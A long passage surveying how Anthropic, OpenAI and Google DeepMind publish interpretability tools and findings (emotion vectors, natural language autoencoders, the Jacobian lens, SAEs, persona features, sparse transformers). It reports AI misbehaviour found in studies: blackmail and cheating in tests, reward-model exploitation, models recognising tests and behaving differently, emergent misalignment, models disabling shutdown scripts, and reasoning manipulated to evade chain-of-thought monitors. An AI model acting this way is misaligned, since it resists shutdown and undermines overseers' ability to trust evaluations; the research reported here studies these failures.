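In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler method. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories per word about characters who feel that emotion. They then recorded Claude's activations on the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. Finally, they removed some patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral text, which left one direction, or "emotion vector", for each word.

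These emotion vectors respond to meaning more than to wording. When the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, the emotion readings changed with how dangerous the dose was.

To see whether the vectors affect behaviour, the team asked Claude to choose between every possible pair of 64 activities and turned the choices into chess-style Elo scores. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher. Adding that vector while Claude read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Emotion vectors also affected how often Claude resorted to blackmail in tests and cheated on tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and say they don't imply that Claude feels anything.

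### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produced some of the Thread's most directly useful results. An NLA uses two copies of a model. The first describes an activation in words, and the second rebuilds the activation from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, because without this step the first copy produced nonsense. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately. The finished NLAs recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

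In one test, an AI agent had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with NLAs found this cause 12 to 15% of the time without seeing the model's training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without NLAs.

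That's a big relative improvement, but the agents still failed most of the time. NLAs also produce false details, such as quotes that are not in the text, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and check them by other means. NLAs are also slow, because they generate hundreds of tokens to describe a single activation.

### The Jacobian lens

The workspace paper, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The researchers compute one from a layer $\ell$ to the final layer and average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

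$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. To read $h_{\ell,t}$, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's last step, which turns final activations into a score for every word or word piece.

An older tool, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by $J_\ell$. Suppose a model's activations have two numbers, and its last step uses the first as the score for "web" and the second as the score for "spider". A middle layer stores the two scores in reverse order, and the later layers, on average, swap them back. If the middle layer's activation is (3, 0.5), the logit lens outputs "web". Multiplying by $J_\ell$ first gives (0.5, 3), so the J-lens correctly outputs "spider".

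Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space, and they argue that it works like a mental workspace. As evidence, they split Claude's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for 6 or 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked Claude to think of, say, a sport, and then swapped the representation of its choice for that of another. Swapping only the J-space part moved the new choice into Claude's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

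The workspace seems to matter much more for reasoning than for routine writing. In one experiment, the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then said the passage was in French, and it answered "the franc" when asked for the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

### Artefacts from the four projects

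| Project | Claude models studied | What Anthropic released | Models the tools work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing, March 2025 | 3.5 Haiku | Interface code with the paper; a library for building attribution graphs two months later | Open-weight models |
| Emotion concepts, April 2026 | Sonnet 4.5 | The word list, the procedure and sample stories, in the paper | None |
| NLAs, May 2026 | Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Training code and four trained NLAs | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and 12B, Qwen 2.5 7B |
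| J-lens, July 2026 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Code and test prompts, with browsable results on Neuronpedia | Open-weight models |

Anthropic has become faster at releasing tools. Its 2024 SAE paper came with no code. Participants in its fellowship programme built the circuit-tracing library with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, and Anthropic announced it in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), nine weeks after the circuit-tracing paper. The company released the code and trained tools for NLAs at the same time as the paper. The emotions paper does not fit this trend, as its introduction mentions no release of code or tools, unlike those of the circuit-tracing and NLA papers. However, the method is simple enough to repeat on an open-weight model from the description.

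None of the tools in the table were trained on Claude. The reasons may differ, because Claude versions of these tools would reveal very different amounts about the model. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study, so releasing a Claude NLA would come close to releasing the weights Anthropic keeps private. A J-lens for Claude would be a square table of numbers for each layer, and an emotion vector would be a single list of numbers. Both would disclose the residual width, as an SAE would, but neither would let anyone run the model.

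The papers are also more precise about open models than about Claude. The NLA paper is vague about which layer of Claude it used, but the file names in kitft's *NLA Models*, the collection of released NLAs, give exact layers, such as layer 53 for Llama 3.3 70B. Gurnee and colleagues rescale Claude's layers to run from 0 to 100 so that readers can treat the numbers as percentages, but this also hides how many layers Claude has.

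### Rebuilding the methods on open-weight models

Outsiders often reproduce Anthropic's methods within days, and sometimes develop them independently. *Transformer Circuits*, a list of forum posts, includes an open-source replication of the Thread's October 2024 note on crosscoders (SAEs that read several layers or models at once), posted two days after the note. While preparing the NLA paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned that another researcher, Chalnev, had arrived at nearly the same method. Keeping NLAs secret would therefore have given Anthropic little lead over other researchers.

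The J-lens spread quickly, partly because it takes little compute to make. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, contributed to the external commentary and replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He reported that ten prompts of 128 tokens were enough to make a usable lens. He found the evidence that models have some kind of working memory persuasive, but was less sure of the more detailed claims about its properties. On some prompts in Qwen, for example, replacing the final answer worked about as well as replacing the intermediate step, which weakens the case that those prompts involve two separate steps.

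Other researchers soon improved on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues had found its readings noisy and mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of Claude's layers, and concluded that the workspace starts after that. *R-Lens* suggests that these poor readings came partly from the lens itself, because errors build up as the calculation passes backwards through many layers. It treats certain quantities in the calculation as constants, which reduces those errors and requires almost no extra computation. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the new version finds "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi", while the original finds it at layer 14.

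The advantage was absent in the smallest models the researchers tested and largest in the biggest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Finding a word in an early layer doesn't prove that the model uses it there, so they removed the directions that each lens had found for the intermediate word in 30 two-step questions. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens directions. So the early layers of these models contain usable concepts that the J-lens missed, though only Anthropic can check whether the same is true of Claude.

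Rebuilding the lens also showed that the code contains details missing from the published formula. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, an outsider's set of lenses for an open model at different stages of training, comes with notes on how to match Anthropic's version. For example, the calculation stops one layer before the last and skips the first four tokens. Someone working from the formula alone could easily record activations on the wrong side of a layer without noticing, because the resulting lens is so similar to the correct one that the difference looks "like noise rather than a bug".

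*J-Lens*, a post on LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, but GPT-2 is much older and smaller than Claude and may not have much of a workspace to find. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers both versions of the lens for eight open models, and Neuronpedia announced a further variant, the "J++ Lens", in October 2026.

NLAs cost much more to train, so outsiders have mostly used the ones Anthropic provided. Neuronpedia runs two of them for anyone to try, on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* translated 45 SAE features from Qwen into Gemma's activations and got plausible descriptions from the Gemma NLA. At least one outsider, ceselder, has trained a new NLA from scratch. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports that it recovers about 78% of the variance, near the top of the range Anthropic reported for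 its own.

Anthropic's rivals can use all of this too. Nanda wrote that he would like to replicate the J-lens to audit Gemini and expected it to be moderately useful. By publishing the method, Anthropic offered a competitor a safety tool for a model that Anthropic can't inspect, without having to reveal anything about Claude's size or weights.

### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic also reports interpretability findings in system cards, which include the results of its pre-release audits for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Its interpretability researchers take part in these audits. A Thread paper usually presents a method and uses Claude to demonstrate it, whereas a system card covers one model and includes interpretability as one kind of evidence among many.

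In a recent example, Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before it put the model on sale and before it had published a paper on how NLAs work. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Anthropic's researchers applied NLAs to five such conversations and found references to the eventual language well before the model switched to it. One of the messages mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The investigation led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

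Research in the Thread can also complicate what a system card reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 internally represented 16 evaluations from Anthropic's system cards as tests. In 10 of them, signs of this appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested in its output. The signs appeared in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website.

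If a model behaves well partly because it has recognised a test, its results are a less reliable guide to how it will behave in use. Anthropic published this finding even though it makes the company's own safety evidence look weaker. The researchers warn that the percentages are only good for comparing one test with another. They checked 50 random tokens from each transcript, and in a long blackmail test this missed cases where the model had openly written that it was being tested.

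## OpenAI's record: neuron explanations, open tools and later papers

OpenAI publishes its interpretability research as papers, code releases and blog posts across several websites, and has no equivalent of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Most of the tools it has released are for small or old models, but some of its findings are about models it sells.

### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers had been reading the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. That takes far too long for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published on 9 May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to automate the job with GPT-4. They studied the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model whose weights OpenAI had released in 2019.

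The method has three steps. First, GPT-4 reads some passages along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "words for bad weather". Next, GPT-4 sees only the explanation and some text, and guesses how active the neuron would be on each token. The team called this simulation. Finally, a program compares the guesses with the real activations and gives the explanation a score. The score is essentially a correlation, which Neuronpedia, in its own version of the scorer, computes on a scale from -1 to 1:

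$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\;\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the simulated one, and the bars mark averages. Take a made-up neuron and the explanation "words for bad weather":

| | The | storm | hit | the | coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

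The averages are 3 and 2. The top of the fraction is 50 and the bottom is $\sqrt{48 \times 80}$, or about 62, so the explanation scores 0.81. An explanation that also covered coasts, and led GPT-4 to guess 5 for the last token, would score 0.97. One that led GPT-4 to guess 10 for "hit" and 0 for everything else would score -0.16.

OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. That threshold is fairly lenient, since the made-up explanation above passes it while missing the coast entirely. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores rose when the team asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its answer, and more capable explainers did better on average. But the method worked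 badly on larger models, and Atkinson and Feucht (2024) also point out in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes, that scores drop sharply as the model being explained grows.

Some of the limits come from the approach itself. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to something people have no word for, so that no short explanation fits. The explanations also cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or might count sentences. A high score reflects only a correlation on the texts tested, so the explanation could fail badly on unusual text.

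OpenAI released all its neuron explanations, good and bad, with their scores, its code and a website for browsing them. The data allowed outsiders to find faults. Researchers later tested the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in and found high error rates, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the explanations implied.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights and activations private, but this was a small obstacle to repeating the work. The explainer just has to read and write text, which customers can have GPT-4 do through OpenAI's API. Only the model being explained has to expose its activations, and GPT-2 XL's weights were public. (Studies of Claude's activations are harder to repeat because the model under study is the private one.) Researchers could also use a different explainer. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2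 features would cost about $1,300 with the open-weight model Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods.

### GPT-2 autoencoders and the Transformer Debugger

In December 2023, two months after Anthropic's paper on SAEs for a one-layer transformer, OpenAI released SAEs for GPT-2 small. The documentation, *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*, describes two SAEs for each of the model's 12 layers, one trained on the layer's MLP neurons and the other on the MLP's output. Each SAE has 32,768 features. Training used about 64 million tokens, about 1/600 as many as OpenAI later used for its largest GPT-4 SAE. OpenAI also released code and a file of activations for each feature. Neuronpedia lists no earlier SAEs for GPT-2 small.

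The Transformer Debugger combined these SAEs with the neuron explanations. *Transformer Debugger* (2024), which the company's Superalignment team posted on 12 March, describes it as a tool for studying circuits in small language models. A user can ask why the model chose one next token over another. The tool finds the neurons, attention heads and SAE features that contributed most, shows automatically written explanations of them, and traces the connections between them. The user can also switch off a component to see what changes. OpenAI demonstrated the tool on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary". InfoQ (2024) noted that people could explore a model this way without writing code.

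Outsiders quickly adopted parts of this work. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the post that relaunched Neuronpedia as a platform for SAE research, describes using OpenAI's explanation method on SAE features, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the explainer. The site's developers found the explanations "not currently amazing" but useful as a start, and considered adding functions like the debugger's.

### The break-up of the Superalignment team

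OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. Fortune (2024) reported in May that the team had disbanded and, according to about half a dozen sources, had never received the promised computing power. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, based on Wired's reporting, said that OpenAI would absorb the work into its other research and that co-founder John Schulman would lead research on the risks of more powerful models.

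The interpretability researchers had started to leave before then. William Saunders had managed the team of four that built the Transformer Debugger. He wrote on a forum, as William S, that he resigned on 15 February 2024, nearly four weeks before the tool was released.

It is hard to say how much interpretability research OpenAI lost as a result. Superalignment did much more than interpretability, so the whole team's shortage of computing power does not show what the interpretability researchers went without. The GPT-4 SAE paper came out in June 2024, after the break-up, and OpenAI's next large interpretability paper came a year later. That gap is consistent with the break-up having slowed the work, but a large paper can easily take a year anyway. In December 2024, Atkinson and Feucht called the group that wrote the neuron paper the "departed but not forgotten" OpenAI Interpretability team.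 That was partly wrong, or became so, because two of the neuron paper's ten authors, Leo Gao and Dan Mossing, went on to write OpenAI's main interpretability papers of 2025 with newer colleagues. A personal blog, mishka_discord (2025), quotes a November 2025 MIT Technology Review article describing Mossing as the leader of OpenAI's mechanistic interpretability team, so the company either still had such a team or had formed one again.

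### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier finding by Betley and colleagues that GPT-4o starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training on insecure code. OpenAI's team produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For example, after training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

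To find the cause, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model, the version that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They ran the SAE on GPT-4o before and after the bad-advice training and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misbehaviour. The strongest responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the versions trained on bad advice behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model learns many personas from its training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give it, which also brings out the rest of their behaviour.

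The feature may also give early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, it was already clearly more active, although the models still scored 0% on the team's test for misalignment. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they knew in advance what misbehaviour to look for, had 44 prompts that could bring it out, and compared models that differed only by a brief period of training.

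The paper lists the SAE's settings in detail, including a learning rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 136 billion training tokens, but describes the layer only as the middle one. Another setting is 512. The rule of thumb in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper would put that number close to half the residual width, but the team almost certainly didn't apply the rule, since GPT-4o would then be only about a twelfth as wide as GPT-3. GPT-4o's size therefore can't be inferred from the number. Wang and colleagues interpreted the features using public text instead of OpenAI's private training data, much as Anthropic had done with Claude.

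OpenAI's announcement of 18 June 2025, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, pointed outside researchers to open-weight models that another group, Turner and colleagues, had made to study the same effect. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme supplied some of the missing tools. They had started a similar project the month before and dropped it when they learned of OpenAI's. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), they shared their SAEs and early results on Llama and Qwen.

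### What gpt-oss lets outsiders examine

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2 six years earlier. Outsiders can now record activations, train SAEs and probes, and try steering on an OpenAI model that resembles the ones people use today. They can also retrain it on bad advice and look for persona features themselves. The models' residual width, 2,880, is public too.

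Both models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone who runs them can read all of it, whereas OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its commercial models. Outside researchers can therefore compare what these models write while working on a problem with their activations at the same moment, which they can't do with the commercial models. For example, if a probe suggests that a model has recognised that it is being tested, a researcher can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

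OpenAI kept the gpt-oss training data private and released only the finished models, so nobody outside the company can train an SAE on the original base version, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-4o. A result on gpt-oss also may not hold for OpenAI's commercial models, which are different and mostly newer. The release let outsiders study two OpenAI models, but it didn't make any of the company's published findings about GPT-4 or GPT-4o easier to check.

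### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's second large paper of 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, was published on 13 November. It describes models trained to be less tangled from the start, whereas SAEs are meant to untangle a model after training. The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was left. Each neuron then has so few connections that a person can follow them.

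The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

Besides the quotation-mark circuit, the researchers worked out how a model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An early layer detects opening brackets, and an attention step averages that signal over all the tokens so far. If the average is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. In a nested list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of only 0.05, so the model would wrongly write one.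 The real model did make this mistake on long lists. The team also got it to wrongly write two brackets for a simple list by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment above it. Predictions like these are better evidence of understanding than a plausible label on a feature, because they could easily have turned out wrong.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers expect that they will probably never match frontier models. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, even for tasks chosen because they looked simple. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still described keeping these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as a challenge.

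Some researchers also doubt whether the circuits show what the full model does. The team removed parts of the model by fixing their activations at their average values, which they admit is an imperfect test. A circuit could in principle do the task differently from the full model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) cites a forum post from the same year whose title describes the circuits as potentially "interpretable yet unfaithful".

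OpenAI released all the sparse models, and users can browse one in Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python*, listed under February 2026. The paper also tests "bridges", small networks that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. In early trials, the researchers changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other type. They would like to use this on frontier models for narrow but important subjects such as deception. Those bridges might be harder to share, because a bridge to a commercial model would have to match its residual width, and releasing the bridge would reveal that secret, as releasing an SAE would.

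### The alignment research blog

OpenAI opened an alignment research blog at the start of December 2025. Its introductory post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook for early, small or quickly changing ideas that don't suit a full paper. OpenAI said it wanted to share work it would not otherwise have published. In *Announcing*, a forum post about the launch, a member of OpenAI's Alignment team gave a personal account of why the company needed the blog. On joining in January, the researcher had found more safety research than expected, much of it too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog. Both posts are about safety research in general, but if the same was true of interpretability, some of OpenAI's earlier results probably went unpublished because there was no suitable place for them, rather than because the company wanted to keep them secret.

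Interpretability appeared on the blog from the start. On 1 December, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, described a cheaper way to find the features behind a bad answer. Steering with each of about two million features would take too long, so they estimate the effect of feature $i$ from a single calculation:

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

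Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the model's activation on a token of the prompt, and $\bar a$ is its average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g$ measures how the loss on an answer changes with the activation, and a lower loss means the model is more likely to give that answer. If moving one unit along $d_i$ lowers the loss on a bad answer by 0.2, and the activation is 3 units above average in that direction, the feature's score for that answer is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If its score for a good answer to the same prompt is 0.1, the difference of 0.5 suggests that the feature raises the likelihood of the bad answer more than that of the good one. The researchers average these differences over many prompts and test the 100 highest-ranking features by steering.

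They tried this on a model trained to give false health information and on another that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature ranked first for both. They called it the "provocative" feature because it responds to heated political writing and steering with it produced aggressive and extreme text. Features chosen this way could change the behaviour more often than those chosen by the persona paper's method. The post doesn't name the models it studied.

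A second post that month, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, does name its model, GPT-4o. It covers the features that become less active after training on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most is strongly active where the assistant's reply begins, and restoring it brought misbehaviour below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. OpenAI still used the 2023 explanation method to label the features, with GPT-5 as the explainer.

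### Output in 2026

OpenAI seems to have published little mechanistic interpretability in 2026. This could be wrong, because the company has no central list of such work and short posts are easy to miss. It has published more on interpretability as it defines the term, which more broadly includes reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Early in the year, for example, OpenAI introduced CoT-Control and reported that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on reading them.

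By September, the company's chief scientist was less optimistic. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls monitoring chains of thought OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave in new situations, but writes that the company's own tests show it can rely on this less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki sees great value in combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a model's activations, and says OpenAI is working on it. So the company has a growing practical use for interpretability, though it has published little interpretability research lately.

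### Separate releases

| Work | Date | Model studied | Main artefacts released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron explanations | May 2023 | GPT-2 XL, explained by GPT-4 | Explanations and scores for every neuron, code, viewer |
| First GPT-2 SAEs | December 2023 | GPT-2 small | SAEs, code, feature activations |
| Transformer Debugger | March 2024 | Small models, including GPT-2 small | The tool and its code |
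| GPT-4 SAEs | June 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-2 small | Code, feature viewer, SAEs for GPT-2 small |
| Persona features | June 2025 | GPT-4o and o3-mini | Data and prompt templates, in the paper |
| Weight-sparse transformers | November 2025 | Small models built for the study | All model weights and circuits, visualization code |
| Alignment blog posts | December 2025 | GPT-4o and unnamed models | None mentioned in the posts |

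All the trained tools in the table work on models whose weights are public, as in the comparison of the 2024 releases. The table omits a 2025 paper on probing by Tillman and Mossing, which Wang and colleagues cite, and may omit other small items.

The debugger uses the neuron explanations, the persona paper uses the SAE recipe from the GPT-4 paper, and both blog posts extend the persona paper. But OpenAI published these closely connected works across a code repository, a forum, its main website and its alignment blog, so readers have to piece the series together from citations. By November 2026, OpenAI was presenting the alignment blog as a place for informal updates on all kinds of safety work, including Pachocki's essay and a method for choosing which conversations to test, rather than as a regular home for this series.

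## Google DeepMind's record: team updates, Gemma Scope 2 and work on Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studies both the open-weight Gemma models and the closed Gemini models, so its record shows how much the same researchers disclose about each. The team publishes formal papers and also posts informal results on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss work in progress.

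### Updates on the Alignment Forum

The series began on 19 April 2024 with *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, in which Nanda (2024) credited Anthropic's monthly updates as the inspiration. It contained early steps in larger projects, small investigations, replications and negative results, none of which yet met the team's bar for a paper. At the time, the team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on how SAEs work.

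Google DeepMind has published updates much less regularly than Anthropic. *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists the team's posts up to 21 June 2026: a second update eleven months after the first, two strategy essays in December 2025, and five posts of results within about a week in June 2026. The June posts presumably cover many months of work, so the publication dates are a poor guide to when the team did the research.

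### The negative SAE results of March 2025

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs without a good way to tell whether they worked. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare an SAE's features with, and a lower reconstruction error doesn't show that the features are useful. The second update, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues), therefore used a practical task that anyone could score. The team tried to detect harmful requests from users, including those disguised with a jailbreak.

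They compared two kinds of probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, while an SAE probe uses only one or a few features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with so few inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, with another 1,014 for validation. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The researchers added four jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also turned some harmful text into harmless prompts, for example by asking the model only to count the words in it. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making harmful text harmless, such as asking the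 model to repeat it in capitals.

The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations | About 0.002 lower | About 0.05 lower |
| About 20 SAE features | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
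| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training data | Worse than the linear probe |

On new prompts, the ordinary probe would put about one pair in 1,000 in the wrong order, and the probe on the reconstruction about 50 in 1,000. The SAE had evidently discarded some information about harmful intent. The team suspected its SAEs were at a disadvantage because, for the original Gemma Scope, it had not trained them on the model's own chat replies. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap.

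SAEs did help the researchers find a fault in the data. One feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this clue and others like it, which probably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified a change of direction, because harmful intent might be too vague a concept for a few features to capture, or their SAEs might have missed the relevant features. But other groups had found similar problems when they used SAEs to steer models and to remove knowledge from them. The team decided to give basic SAE research lower priority and speculated that the whole field had invested too much in it. It still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

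### What others gained from a negative result

When researchers publish only their successes, other groups waste time and, with SAEs, a lot of computing power repeating the failures. A method can also easily look successful because it was compared with a weak alternative. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers who had run similar tests wrote that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared when they found a simple but strong method to compare SAEs with.

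The case against SAE probes also has peer-reviewed support. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion, though it isn't fully independent confirmation because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the paper and the forum post.

Outsiders could also check most of the team's experiment. Gemma 2, the original SAEs and most of the datasets were already public, although one part of the final test came from an internal set of chats. An Anthropic team had reported that SAE features were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. Smith and colleagues suggested that the two teams' results differ because the signal is in different places. In Gemma, evidence of harmful intent seems to collect at the end of the user's message, whereas combining features from the whole prompt helped in Anthropic's task. Both teams described their experiments,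 so others can test this explanation.

The negative result could also save rival companies from an expensive dead end, so a company interested only in its competitive position would have had some reason to withhold it. But publishing did little harm to Google DeepMind's competitive position, since the work was on Gemma and revealed nothing about how Gemini is built.

### The pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of problems that it considers important for the safety of future AI. The team now wants researchers to try simple methods before complicated ones and to test their progress on "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

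The essay uses the team's SAE research as an example of what to avoid. The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by judging SAEs on reconstruction error and sparsity, and that it would have learned faster from practical tasks.

Another example came from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the model had often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from SAEs.

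The team's own example was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish maths problems. Methods that use a model's internals took substantial resources to apply to a model like this, so the researchers read its chain of thought and tried different prompts. They concluded that conflicting instructions had confused Gemini. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

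Outsiders can check findings like this more easily than most research on closed models, because they can send Gemini the same prompts. But when the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown, Google DeepMind's researchers could only speculate about the cause, because those models are closed to them.

Some readers disliked the change. One commenter argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. In the essay, the team says its members disagree about how much of this kind of research to do. It also says that it has a lot of autonomy and did not change course to prove itself useful to Google. The change makes Gemini a more attractive subject, and outsiders can see much less of Gemini than of Gemma. For example, the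 team searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for odd behaviour and found the model writing "My trust in reality is fading". The essay quotes that line, but only people inside the company can search the transcripts.

### Gemma Scope 2

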